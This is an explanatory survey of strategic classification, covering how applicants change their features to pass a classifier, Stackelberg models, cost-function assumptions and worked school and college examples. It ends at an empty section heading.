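# Strategic classification with fully informed, rational agents: the standard model and its assumptions

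## Why applicants change their features, and how the model began

Strategic classification is the study of decisions about people who can change what the decision-maker sees of them. When a bank scores loan applicants on their finances, or a college ranks candidates on their records, the applicants have a reason to make themselves look better on paper.

The usual example is the number of books in a home. Evans, Kelley and colleagues (2010), in *Family scholarly culture and educational success*, pooled surveys that asked more than 70,000 people in 27 nations roughly how many books their family home had when they were 14. Children from homes with many books got about three more years of schooling than children from homes with none, even after allowing for their parents' education, occupation and class. Counting the books at home would therefore help a school pick out promising pupils. But Hardt,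 Megiddo and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Strategic Classification* that books are fairly cheap, and parents who know that the number matters can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

Books kept in an attic do nothing for the child. Evans and colleagues treated the number of books as a sign that a family reads books, enjoys them and talks about them. They checked this where they had data, and found that in Australia only 2% of parents with 100 or more books never read. They considered that a family might own books without this culture, for instance by inheriting them, but judged it unlikely. That seems right for families who own books mainly to read them, but it stops being right once a school awards places based on how many books a family owns.

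Hardt and colleagues call this gaming, by which they mean using methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules but bring an advantage nobody intended. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, gives more everyday examples, such as opening extra credit accounts before applying for a loan or switching schools to get a better class rank. Some changes are real improvements, as when a student studies harder to pass an admissions threshold and becomes a better candidate. The standard model treats every change as gaming.

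### Features, labels and accuracy

The agent is the person or firm being judged, and the decision-maker chooses the rule for judging them. A feature is a measurable trait, such as a test mark or a number of books, and an agent's features form a list of numbers, x. The true label is the fact the decision-maker cares about but usually cannot observe before deciding, such as whether a pupil will do well or a borrower will repay. It takes two values, qualified and unqualified. A classifier is a rule that turns any list of features into "accept" or "reject", and the decision-maker normally builds it from past cases with recorded features and labels.

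Most of the theory concerns a simple rule, the linear threshold classifier. It multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results to get a score, and accepts the agent if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose a school gives one point for each mark in an entrance test and a tenth of a point for each book at home, and admits any child with at least 70 points. A girl with 62 marks and 50 books has 67 points, so her parents can get her in by buying 30 more books.

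Accuracy is the share of agents for whom the decision matches the true label. Machine learning ordinarily rests on the assumption that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones, meaning the same mix of features and labels, so that a rule that was accurate on the old data will be about as accurate on the new. Here the assumption fails for a particular reason, which is that the rule itself changes the mix. Write h(x) for the true label of an agent who starts with features x, f for the classifier, and Δ(x) for the features that the agent ends up presenting. The accuracy that matters is then

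Pr[ h(x) = f(Δ(x)) ],

with the label taken from the agent's original features and the decision from the altered ones. A classifier can do very well on the old data, where Δ(x) is just x, and badly on this measure.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart proposed in 1975 while discussing monetary policy. In his wording, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) applies this version to scoring algorithms. Hardt and colleagues use a looser, more familiar version, in which a measure stops being a good one when it becomes the public's goal.

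The words "tend to" matter because the damage depends on how people respond, and a statistician can sometimes undo it. Hennessy and Goodhart consider a case where the output is a predicted number instead of a yes or no. Suppose the prediction puts weight β on some feature, and each agent wants as high a prediction as possible. Raising the feature by a costs the agent (c/2)a² and raises the prediction by βa, so the agent chooses a = β/c, and the prediction comes out too high by β²/c. This error is the same for everybody, so a statistician who knows c can subtract it and recover the predictions that unmanipulated data would have given. Each agent still bears a cost of β²/(2c) for a manipulation that gains them nothing, but any agent who stopped would be worse off, because their prediction would then be β²/c too low.

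Under an accept-or-reject rule, agents who already pass have no reason to change their features, and agents far below the threshold may find doing so not worthwhile. Because only some agents change their features, subtracting the same amount from everyone's features does not recover the original data.

### One side commits, the other responds

If people respond to the rule, the decision-maker has to consider their responses before choosing it. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. One player, the leader, commits to a move, and the other, the follower, sees that move before replying. In strategic classification, the decision-maker leads by announcing a classifier before seeing the agents. Each agent looks at the classifier and their own features, then decides which features to present, weighing the reward for acceptance against the cost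 of the change. The decision-maker then applies the classifier to the features the agent presents.

The leader solves the game backwards, working out how the agents would respond to each available classifier and then choosing the one that would be most accurate given those responses. That choice, together with the agents' responses to it, is a Stackelberg equilibrium.

In the school example, if no family will buy more than 30 books, which add three points, the school can admit only the children who originally had at least 70 points by announcing a threshold of 73. The girl on 67 would need 60 more books, so her parents don't buy any. A boy who starts on 71 gets in, but his parents have to buy 20 books for a place he would have got for free if the school could have used the original scores.

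All this assumes that the agents can see the classifier. Hardt and colleagues note that fear of gaming is a common reason for keeping classifiers secret, with credit scoring the main example. They think secrecy is a weak defence, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule by watching whom it accepts. They add that regulation sometimes requires openness, but allow that in some cases the analysis may show that good classification needs secrecy.

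The law entitles applicants to some information about how they are assessed, but not to full information. In the United States, the credit rules published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau require a lender who refuses an applicant to give the specific reasons, or notice of the right to receive them. In Europe, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar question in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), after an Austrian mobile operator relied on an automated credit check to refuse a customer a contract worth €10 a month. The court held that the customer was entitled to learn which personal data had been used in the assessment and how. It added that explaining how far different data would have changed the result could be appropriate, and that handing over the algorithm alone would not be a sufficient explanation.

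Rules like these give a refused applicant something to act on, but they don't reveal the exact weights and threshold, which an agent in the standard model knows. Podimata traces this stronger assumption to the Stackelberg game, which the first papers borrowed. In that game, the leader announces the strategy. Podimata considers full information useful for finding out what is possible in the worst case, but "far from the truth" as a description of real applicants.

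### From spammers to students

The worry that a prediction can change what it predicts is much older than machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so become wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still be correct under some conditions. If the outcome varies continuously with the published forecast, and both lie between 0 and 1, then a graph of outcome against forecast must meet the diagonal, and the forecast at that point comes true even after publication. The admissions problem differs from theirs because applicants change the evidence used to predict the outcome, not the outcome itself.

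Computer scientists came to the question through spam. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modeled a game between a classifier and an adversary who alters malicious messages to get them through. They assumed, as most later work did, that each player knows everything relevant about the other. In one of their tests, the spammer gained 20 units for each message that got through and lost one for each word added, so it was worth adding up to 20 innocent-looking words. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages when they were unaltered and all of them when the spammer altered them. A filter that allowed for the spammer's best strategy missed 93 and blocked none of the 2,412 legitimate messages.

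Neither side in this game commits to a strategy. The spammer responds to a filter whose designer had not considered spammers, and the designer then responds to the spammer. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the word-adding game for more rounds, it never settled. Words that the spammer added became common in spam, so the filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate email and the spammer dropped them. The filter then began treating them as signs of legitimate email again, and its performance alternated between two levels.

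Hardt and colleagues class this work with zero-sum games, in which one player's loss is the other's gain. The game isn't strictly zero-sum, because the filter's owner lost one unit for a missed spam message and between 10 and 1,000 for a blocked legitimate one, while the spammer gained nothing from the blocked mail. But the label fits in a way that matters for later work, because the adversary profits only when the classifier makes a mistake and only the malicious senders can change anything.

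In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) put the moves in the order that the field has mostly used since. The learner first commits to an email filter, and the senders, treated as one player, then adjust their messages. They had two reasons for this set-up. A spammer can probe a filter before writing the next campaign, so a model in which both sides move at once, without seeing each other's choice, gives the spammer too little information. And a fraudster wants to make money, not to maximize the email provider's error rate, so a zero-sum model assumes an opponent more hostile than the real one.

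Their filter was linear, with a score that was a weighted sum of features. They set the senders' cost to the squared Euclidean distance, which is the sum of the squared changes in each feature, so moving a feature twice as far costs four times as much. Under this cost, the senders' best response shifts every feature in proportion to its weight, because that raises the score most for a given cost.

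Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters, whom Podimata credits with introducing strategic classification as a problem, kept the order of moves but changed the follower. They named the players Jury and Contestant. Contestant is an ordinary applicant who wants to be accepted, whether qualified or not, so the game is no longer zero-sum. When a good college admits a good student, for example, the college has made the right decision and the student gets what they want. In a zero-sum game, that correct decision would be a loss for the student, so a strong candidate would hope for rejection and would hide good grades if that were easy enough.

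If applicants simply want to get in, their interests conflict with the college's only when they are unqualified. Since qualified applicants also want to get in, they too may change their features, as Podimata notes, if they can see that the announced rule would otherwise reject them. Dalvi and colleagues' model did not allow for this, because its legitimate senders could not alter their mail.

Hardt and colleagues also differed from Brückner and Scheffer in defining the equilibrium over the whole population of applicants rather than over the sample of data in hand. They therefore had to prove that a classifier learned from a limited number of examples would work on people outside that sample. Their main results also use a different family of cost functions, which they call separable, where the cost of a change is the value of the new features minus the value of the original ones. Brückner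 and Scheffer's squared distance is not separable, so neither paper's results include the other's.

*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) later called this model of the agent "standard microfoundations", a phrase from macroeconomics. In the 1970s Robert Lucas criticised economists who predicted the effects of a new policy from statistical patterns in old data, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes, which changes the patterns. Many economists responded by trying to build their theories of the whole economy on assumptions about individuals, called microfoundations. They usually assumed that each individual has accurate information and makes the best possible use of it.

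The parallel with classification is close. The decision-maker wants to predict a population's features once a rule is in force, and does so by assuming that each agent knows the classifier exactly and picks the features that give the largest reward net of cost. Jagadeesan and colleagues found this assumption behind most of the existing work, including all three earlier papers discussed here. They argue that it is a poor basis for studying strategic behaviour in accept-or-reject decisions. One of them, Moritz Hardt, had co-written the 2015 paper.

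## The agent's choice: when to change features and by how much

An agent in the standard model has one problem to solve. Starting from features x and knowing the classifier f, the agent picks the features x' that maximize

γ f(x') − c(x, x').

Here f(x') is 1 if the classifier accepts x' and 0 if it rejects x'. The reward γ is what the agent gains from acceptance, and c(x, x') is the cost of changing x to x'. This cost is never negative, and it is zero if the agent keeps its original features. Jagadeesan and colleagues set out the problem in this form. Its solution is the agent's best response, Δ(x).

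The reward is all or nothing. If a school admits only children who score at least 70, a child who raises their score from 60 to 69 gets no more than a child who stays at 60, even though the family has paid for the improvement.

### Three cases

A linear threshold rule with weights w and threshold b accepts x' if the score, w·x', is at least b.

Suppose first that the rule accepts the agent's original features. Keeping them earns the full reward at zero cost, and no other choice can do better, so the agent doesn't change them.

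Now suppose the rule rejects them. Staying put is worth 0. Moving to other features that the rule also rejects is worth 0 minus a cost, which is no improvement. Moving to features that the rule accepts is worth γ minus the cost of getting there, so the only accepted point worth considering is the cheapest one. Write m(x) for the cost of reaching it. Then:

- if w·x ≥ b, the agent stays at x;
- if w·x < b and m(x) < γ, the agent moves to the cheapest accepted point;
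- if w·x < b and m(x) > γ, the agent stays at x, because acceptance costs more than it is worth.

This argument doesn't require a linear rule, and Hardt and colleagues state the same result for any classifier. A linear rule does make it easier to find the accepted point with the lowest cost, because its boundary is flat and, for the usual costs, a formula gives that point exactly. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, treat the agent's problem as a search for that point, with a limit on the cost. If the classifier is a neural network, the region it accepts can have almost any shape, and a numerical search may stop at a point that has a lower cost than nearby points but not the lowest cost overall.

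Geary and colleagues point out that letting agents maximize their score minus their cost gives the wrong behaviour, although it avoids the jump between rejection and acceptance because the score changes smoothly. With a squared Euclidean cost, every agent then moves by the same amount in the same direction. Agents who had already passed would incur the cost of a change they don't need, and agents far below the threshold would incur the cost of one that leaves them rejected. That behaviour fits Hennessy and Goodhart's prediction problem, but not an accept-or-reject decision.

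An agent who moves stops exactly at the threshold b. If the destination scored more than b, the agent could stop a little earlier on the straight line towards it and still be accepted, at a lower cost. (This assumes that the cost rises steadily along the line, one of the conditions that the theory places on cost functions.) The rule must also accept a score of exactly b. If it required a higher score, the agent could always find a slightly less costly accepted point nearer the threshold, so there would be no least costly one. Geary and colleagues avoid this problem by making agents clear the boundary by a small fixed margin.

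### Rewards of 1, 2 and γ

Papers define the reward differently, so it is easy to make mistakes when applying a number from one paper to another. Hardt and colleagues label rejection −1 and acceptance 1, and let the agent maximize f(x') − c(x, x'). Acceptance therefore raises the payoff by 2, and a rejected agent moves if it can gain acceptance at a cost below 2. Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2020), in *The Strategic Perceptron*, value rejection at 0 and acceptance at 1, so their agents will accept a cost of up to 1. Podimata writes the reward as γ and usually sets it to 1.

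Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, note that a gain of 2 with cost c leads to the same choices as a gain of 1 with cost c/2. At a cost of 0.5 per unit of distance, an agent who gains 1 will travel up to 2 units, and an agent who gains 2 will travel up to 4. Switching labels so that the gain rises from 1 to 2, without rescaling the cost, therefore doubles the distance every agent is willing to travel.

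The conversion works because multiplying the whole utility by a positive number, or adding a constant, doesn't change which x' is best. Behaviour therefore depends only on the size of the reward relative to the cost. In *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026), for example, agents maximize f(x') − f(x) − λc(x, x'). The term f(x) is fixed before the agent chooses, so it doesn't affect the choice, and dividing the rest by λ gives the usual problem with γ = 1/λ.

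Some models also give each agent a budget for changing its features, as in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024). In that model, an agent whose budget is smaller than its reward makes the same choices as an agent with no budget limit and a reward equal to that budget.

When m(x) equals γ exactly, moving and staying are both worth 0. An indifferent agent stays in Hardt and colleagues' model but moves in Ahmadi and colleagues' model. If features vary continuously, almost nobody is exactly at the limit, so the tie-breaking rule hardly matters outside proofs. It can matter when scores come in steps. In the school example, suppose 30 books cost exactly what a place is worth. When the school raises its threshold to 73, a child who starts on 70 gets in only if indifferent families buy the books. The calculations below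 assume that indifferent agents move.

### Where the agent goes

Suppose a college gives applicants 0.6 points for each coursework mark and 0.8 points for each exam mark, and accepts anyone with at least 10 points. The reward for being accepted, γ, is 1. Applicant A has 8 marks for coursework and 5 for the exam, which gives 8.8 points, 1.2 short of the threshold. Applicant B has 5 and 6, which gives 7.8 points, 2.2 short. Whether each applicant changes their marks, and which ones, depends on the cost function.

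Ahmadi and colleagues study two costs of changing features and explain when each makes sense. A Euclidean cost is proportional to the straight-line distance between the old and new features, and it suits actions that change several features together. A per-feature linear cost has a separate rate per unit of change in each feature, and it suits cases where each feature has its own action, such as buying books or paying for exam coaching.

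Take the Euclidean cost first, at k per unit of distance. The cheapest accepted point is then the nearest one, and the shortest way to a flat boundary is straight at it, at a right angle. To see this from the score, let δ be the change in features. The rise in score is w·δ, which can never exceed ‖w‖ ‖δ‖, the length of the weights times the length of the change. It equals that product only when δ points in the same direction as w. An agent who is g points short must therefore travel at least g/‖w‖, and can manage with exactly that by going to

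x' = x + g w / ‖w‖².

The cost is kg/‖w‖. In the formula for the change in features, Geary et al. and Ebrahimi et al. both divide by ‖w‖ instead of ‖w‖², which is correct only when the weights have length 1.

The college's weights have length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. At a cost of 0.5 per unit, A moves 1.2 units, adding 0.72 to the coursework mark and 0.96 to the exam mark. This takes A to (8.72, 5.96) at a cost of 0.6, leaving a net gain of 0.4. B would have to move 2.2 units at a cost of 1.1, which is more than the place is worth, so B makes no change.

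With Brückner and Scheffer's squared distance, an agent who moves still chooses the same point, because squaring doesn't change which point is nearest. Squaring changes only how far an agent is willing to move.

With a per-feature linear cost, the agent instead puts the whole change into the feature with the lowest cost per point of score. If feature i costs kᵢ per unit and has a positive weight wᵢ, raising the score by one point through that feature costs kᵢ/wᵢ. Ebrahimi and colleagues call the feature with the lowest ratio the most "bang-for-the-buck". *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) proves the result by a swap argument. If the agent shifts effort from a feature with a higher ratio to the one with the lowest, the score rises for the same total cost, so a plan that changes any higher-ratio feature can't be the lowest-cost way to reach the threshold.

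Suppose each extra coursework mark costs 0.2 and each extra exam mark costs 0.5. Raising the score by one point then costs 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33, through coursework and 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63, through the exam, so A and B would change only their coursework, even though the college gives it less weight. A needs 1.2 points, which is two more coursework marks, and moves to (10, 5) at a cost of 0.4. B needs 2.2 points, or about 3.67 coursework marks, and moves to (8.67, 6) at a cost of about 0.73. B therefore gets in, which was not possible under the Euclidean cost. If only the exam mark could change, B would need 2.75 more exam marks, at a cost of about 1.38, and would not move.

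*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same result with a cost function that assigns a cost to raising features but none to lowering them. When no weight is negative, lowering a feature can't help the agent, so the zero cost of lowering makes no difference.

If two features have the same cost per point, the agent can change either one or any mixture of the two and be accepted at the same total cost, but the features that the decision-maker sees will depend on which option the agent picks. Shrivastava and colleagues assume that the agent picks whichever tied feature comes first in the list. Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification*, assume that the agent and the decision-maker both know which direction the agent will take.

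The agent puts all its change into one feature because each further unit of change in a feature costs the same as the last. Ebrahimi and colleagues also solve the case where changing feature i costs kᵢ times the square of the change, so each further unit costs more than the last. The agent then spreads the change over all the features, in proportion to wᵢ/kᵢ. If kᵢ is 0.2 for coursework and 0.5 for the exam, A would add about 1.17 coursework marks and 0.62 exam marks, for a total cost of about 0.47.

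### How many points an agent will pay for

The reach is the largest rise in score that an agent considers worth the cost. In the school example it was three points. A rejected agent moves if the gap between its score and the threshold is no bigger than the reach. Once we know the reach, we can tell which agents will move without working out a destination and a cost for each one.

The reach depends on how far an agent is willing to move in each direction and on how much moving that way raises the score. Among changes of size 1, as measured by the cost function, those to features with large weights raise the score a lot, and others raise it very little. The largest possible increase in score from a change of size 1 is called the dual norm of the weights. An agent willing to make a change of size 2 can raise the score by twice that much.

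In symbols, suppose the cost is k‖x' − x‖, where ‖ ‖ is a norm, meaning a measure of size that doubles when the change doubles. (A norm also never makes a detour shorter than the direct route.) The dual norm of w is

‖w‖* = max { w·v : ‖v‖ ≤ 1 },

and since the agent will pay for a change of size γ/k at most, the reach is

R = γ‖w‖* / k.

Shen and colleagues derive this for any norm, with 2 in place of γ because they label the outcomes −1 and 1.

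The Euclidean norm is its own dual, so at 0.5 per unit the college's rule has a reach of 1 × 1/0.5 = 2 points. A is 1.2 points short and moves, while B is 2.2 points short and stays. For the per-feature cost, it is simplest to include the rates kᵢ in the norm and set k to 1. The dual norm is then the largest value of wᵢ/kᵢ, which is the most points an agent can gain per unit of cost. Here it is 0.6/0.2 = 3, so the reach is 3 points and both applicants move. At the other extreme, the cost depends only on the largest single change, so an agent who raises one feature can raise all the others by the same amount at no extra cost. The agent therefore raises all the features together, and the dual norm is the sum of the weights.

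Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, extend the formula to costs that rise with the size of the change but not in proportion to it. The reach is then u*‖w‖*, where u* is the largest size of change that costs no more than the reward. If the cost to the college's applicants were 0.5 times the squared distance, u* would be √2, or about 1.41. A would still move, at a cost of 0.72, and B would still stay. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also explain the dual norm in practical terms. The less it costs to move in some direction, the further people can move that way, and the more the decision-maker needs a rule that isn't sensitive to changes in that direction.

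Under all these cost functions, a given change costs the same whatever the agent's starting point. Every agent therefore has the same reach R, and the agents who move are exactly those with original scores from b − R up to, but not including, b. The decision-maker can offset gaming by adding R to the published threshold, as the school did when it asked for 73 points. If the same change cost some agents more than others, each agent could have a different reach.

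An agent's behavior changes abruptly at the lower edge of this band. Under the Euclidean cost, B moves the full 2 units when the college's threshold is 9.8, exactly 2 points above B's score, but does not move at all if the threshold is any higher. Ahmadi and colleagues stress that a tiny change to a classifier can cause a large jump in an agent's behavior, which makes it harder to learn a good classifier from such agents.

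The three cases also determine what a decision-maker can learn from the features that agents present. An agent whom the rule rejects has presented their true features, because agents don't change their features unless the change gets them accepted. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (Balcan and Beyhaghi, 2025) uses this in an algorithm that asks for true labels only from agents it has rejected. Agents who score exactly b have probably changed their features, although a few may have started there. Even when the decision-maker knows in which direction an agent moved, they can't tell how far. Under the Euclidean cost, an applicant whom the college sees at (8.72, 5.96) could have started there, at (7.52, 4.36), or anywhere on the line between the two points.

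### What the derivation assumes

1. The agent knows the classifier exactly. A needs the weights to work out that coursework is the better buy, and the threshold to know when to stop.
2. The agent maximizes exactly. Agents find the cheapest accepted point, land precisely on it, and make the move even if the net gain is tiny.
3. Both sides know the cost function. Agents need it to choose, and the decision-maker needs it to work out the reach. In Podimata's general set-up, the decision-maker knows what agents want and what changes cost them, and lacks only their original features.
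4. Acceptance is worth the same to everyone. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) drops this by giving each agent an individual reward, with Hardt and colleagues' model as the special case where all the rewards are equal. The college example also had A and B paying the same prices.
5. Agents act once and independently. One agent's costs and reward don't depend on what other agents do, and nobody learns by trial and error.
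6. Labels don't change. A's extra marks raise the score without making A any better qualified. Shrivastava and colleagues relax this by drawing the label from the features that the agent ends up with, so that a change made to get in can also make the agent more likely to be qualified.

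## What the cost function is assumed to satisfy

In the college example, applicant B was not admitted under a Euclidean cost but was admitted under a per-feature one. Because the choice of cost function matters so much, proofs about strategic classification begin by restricting it, in at least five different ways. Several of these restrictions are called monotonicity because each makes the cost rise with some quantity, which may be the distance moved, how costly the destination is, or the chance of being qualified. A cost function that meets one of these conditions often violates another.

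### Free staying and growth along a line

Jagadeesan and colleagues call a cost function valid if it meets three conditions:

- it is continuous, so a slight change in the start or the destination changes the cost only slightly;
- c(x, x) = 0, so keeping one's features costs nothing;
- for every point z between x and x' on the straight line that joins them, c(x, z) < c(x, x') and c(z, x) < c(x', x).

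Agents who are already accepted stay where they are because the model assumes that keeping their current features costs nothing. This assumption would fail for features that cost money to maintain. For example, if a firm's safety certificate costs 1.2 to renew and acceptance is worth only 1, the firm would let the certificate lapse and lose its acceptance.

Agents stop exactly at the threshold because c(x, z) < c(x, x'). The same holds for a classifier of any shape, as long as it accepts points on the edge of its accepted region. A bulk discount breaks this condition. In the school example, the girl with 67 points needs 30 more books. If a box of 40 costs less than 30 single books, her parents will buy the box, and the school will see 71 points instead of 70.

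The inequality c(z, x) < c(x', x) means that, of two agents moving to x, the one who starts nearer has the lower cost. With a single feature, the agents who move therefore form an unbroken band just below the threshold. Free coaching offered only to children with fewer than 65 points could leave a gap in this band, since a child on 64 might reach a threshold of 70 while a child on 66 stays put.

If the features lie in a closed and bounded range, a continuous cost function guarantees that one of the accepted points has the lowest cost, so a best response exists.

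A valid cost is zero when the agent doesn't move and rises along every line from the starting point, so every change has a positive cost. The cost can differ between moving from one point to another and moving back. One long move can also cost more than several short ones that cover the same distance. For example, Brückner and Scheffer's squared distance is a valid cost, and under it a single move of two units costs 4, while two moves of one unit cost 2 in total. Agents in the standard model move only once, so they can't lower their cost by splitting a move.

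### Costs as differences in price

Hardt and colleagues start from the price of books. A family that goes from 50 books to 100 pays for the additional 50, and a family that throws books away pays nothing. If g(x) is the price of having features x, the cost of a change is

c(x, x') = max{0, g(x') − g(x)}.

Their general definition lets the start and the destination have different price lists. A cost function is separable if

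c(x, x') = max{0, c₂(x') − c₁(x)},

and every value that c₁ takes is also a value of c₂. If c₁(x) is higher than c₂(x), the agent has a free allowance, as when a charity gives every family its first ten extra books.

The requirement on the values of c₁ and c₂ is meant to give every agent a zero-cost option, which Hardt and colleagues describe as the option not to game. Strictly, it guarantees only that each agent has some destination with zero cost, which need not be the agent's starting point. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024), which gives each social group its own separable cost, states more precisely that every agent has a manipulation with zero cost. For staying put to have zero cost too, c₂(x) must be no higher than c₁(x) at every x, which is automatic when c₁ and c₂ are the same function.

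In the linear special case, each feature has a fixed price αᵢ per unit, and

c(x, x') = max{0, α₁(x'₁ − x₁) + … + α_d(x'_d − x_d)}.

Hardt and colleagues describe this as a cost under which an agent can raise each feature at its own rate and lower it at no cost. But the formula adds up the rises and falls, each weighted by its feature's rate, before comparing the total with zero, so lowering one feature also offsets the cost of raising another. If the total is negative, the cost is zero.

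Suppose again that a coursework mark costs 0.2 and an exam mark costs 0.5. If giving up an exam mark refunds its cost, an applicant can trade one for 2.5 coursework marks at no net cost. The exam mark was worth 0.8 points and the coursework marks are worth 1.5, so the applicant gains 0.7 points. A, who is 1.2 points short, gets in by trading about 1.7 exam marks. B, who is 2.2 points short, gets in by trading about 3.1. The rule then separates applicants only by whether they have enough exam marks to trade. The college can prevent this only by weighting the marks in proportion to their costs, which is the kind of rule that Hardt and colleagues' learning algorithm produces.

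Zero-cost moves also cause trouble in experiments. In *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), Levanon and Rosenfeld point out that linear separable costs are unstable for testing a classifier, because points can move at zero cost whenever the weighted sum of their features doesn't rise. They explain that this is why Hardt and colleagues trained their spam classifier with a linear cost but tested it with a mixture of costs.

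There are two ways to keep the cost linear in each feature's increase without letting a decrease in one feature offset the cost of an increase in another. Shrivastava and colleagues add up the costs of the increases separately and assign zero cost to decreases. Their cost equals the linear separable cost for any change that lowers no feature. They prove that if an agent has a best response under their cost, it has one that lowers no feature.

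The other way is to forbid moves that lower any feature. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan do this in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, where they assume that higher feature values look better to the decision-maker. The cost of moving from x to x' is g(x') − g(x), where g rises with the features, so the cost increases as x' gets further from x. Staying at x costs nothing, and the maximum with zero is unnecessary because the difference is never negative. This might be called an upward-only cost. Under it, the cost is 0.4 for A and about 0.73 for B, as in the earlier per-feature calculation.

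Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan allow two groups to have different cost functions, provided that any upward change is at least as costly for a member of the disadvantaged group as for a member of the other group. Their notion of cost is broader than money, so the condition also covers cases where the same fee is a greater sacrifice for a poorer family.

### Costs tied to the chance of being qualified

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, make the cost depend on the label instead of on prices. They write ℓ(x) for the outcome likelihood, which is the probability that someone with original features x is truly qualified. For a lender, it is the share of applicants with a given financial record who would repay. They call a cost function outcome-monotonic if it meets three conditions for all x, x' and z:

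1. c(x, x') > 0 exactly when ℓ(x') > ℓ(x).
2. c(x, z) > c(x', z) > 0 exactly when ℓ(z) > ℓ(x') > ℓ(x).
3. c(x, z) > c(x, x') > 0 exactly when ℓ(z) > ℓ(x') > ℓ(x).

Under Condition 1, a change has a positive cost if it leads to a higher likelihood and zero cost otherwise, so staying the same or getting worse has no cost. Milli and colleagues' example is that paying back loans is harder than going bankrupt. Under Condition 2, if two agents have the same target, the cost is higher for the one who starts from a lower likelihood. Under Condition 3, a given agent's cost is higher for a higher target.

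The likelihood here is a property of the features rather than the person. When parents fill an attic with unread books, their child then shares features with a group in which a larger proportion of children do well. The change therefore has a cost, even though the child is no better qualified than before.

Milli and colleagues prove from these conditions that the cost depends only on the two likelihoods. Take two destinations, x' and z, with the same likelihood. By condition 1, the costs of reaching them from x are either both zero or both positive. If both are positive and z costs more, condition 3 implies that z has the higher likelihood, which contradicts the assumption of equal likelihood. So the costs are the same. Condition 2 gives the same result for two starting points of equal likelihood. One can therefore write the cost as c_L(l, l'), where l is the likelihood at the start and l'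 the likelihood at the destination.

The lemma simplifies the problem by reducing any number of features to one number per agent. Milli and colleagues use it to calculate the social burden, the average cost to truly qualified agents of being accepted. But the lemma also means that an agent can swap any list of features for any other list of equal likelihood at no cost. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan object that a student may be able to raise an SAT score with a preparation course, but can't change last year's grades, and can't get a higher SAT score for free by accepting a worse record of extracurricular activities.

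The objection does not apply to a single score, such as a credit score, because there is nothing to swap. If people with higher scores are always more likely to repay, ranking applicants by score gives the same order as ranking them by likelihood of repayment.

Outcome-monotonic costs need not be separable. One that Milli and colleagues' framework covers is the square of the gain in likelihood:

c_L(l, l') = (l' − l)² if l' > l, and 0 otherwise.

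For an agent who starts at 0.5, reaching 0.7 has a cost of 0.04 and reaching 0.9 has a cost of 0.16, a difference of 0.12. For an agent who starts at 0.6, the costs are 0.01 and 0.09, a difference of 0.08. Under a separable cost, the difference would have to be the same for both agents, because it would depend only on the two targets. Separable costs also aren't always outcome-monotonic, since a feature's cost may be unrelated to how well it predicts the outcome, as with the price of a book and success at school.

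### Costs that depend only on distance

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld use neither prices nor likelihoods. A distance cost has the form

c(x, x') = φ(‖x' − x‖),

where ‖ ‖ is a norm and φ is a function that never decreases. The Euclidean norm, sometimes squared, is by far the most common choice in the field, they report. Their definition also covers costs such as φ(r) = ln(1 + r), under which each further unit of change costs less than the last. If acceptance is worth 1, the college's applicants would then travel up to about 1.72 units. A would still move, at a cost of 0.79, and B would still stay.

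Because φ only has to be non-decreasing, it can be flat in places. For example, a college might charge 0.5 to resubmit an application, however much the applicant changes. Someone who has paid the fee gains nothing by stopping at the threshold, and may well go far beyond it. So a distance cost isn't always valid. It is valid if φ is continuous, starts at φ(0) = 0 and strictly increases, because a point partway along a straight line is always nearer to the start than the far end is.

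Many valid costs are not distance costs. A norm gives a change and its reverse the same size, so a distance cost can't make gaining weight harder or easier than losing it. A distance cost also ignores where the agent starts. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* calls costs that depend only on the change "instance-invariant" and costs that also depend on the starting point "instance-wise". Only instance-invariant costs guarantee that every agent has the same reach under a linear rule.

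Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld allow features to interact through a table of numbers called the cost matrix. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) adopts the same cost, and explains that entries off the matrix's diagonal let a change in one feature affect the cost of changing another. For two school subjects, the cost of changing the marks by v₁ and v₂ might be

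√(v₁² + v₂² − v₁v₂).

Raising one mark by a unit then costs 1. Raising both by a unit also costs 1, as might happen if the same study habits help in both subjects. Raising one by a unit and lowering the other by a unit costs about 1.73. Without the last term, either change to both marks would cost about 1.41.

Some papers drop the cost function and work instead with the set of points each agent can reach. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026), for example, states its assumptions in terms of these neighborhoods.

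### Is getting worse free?

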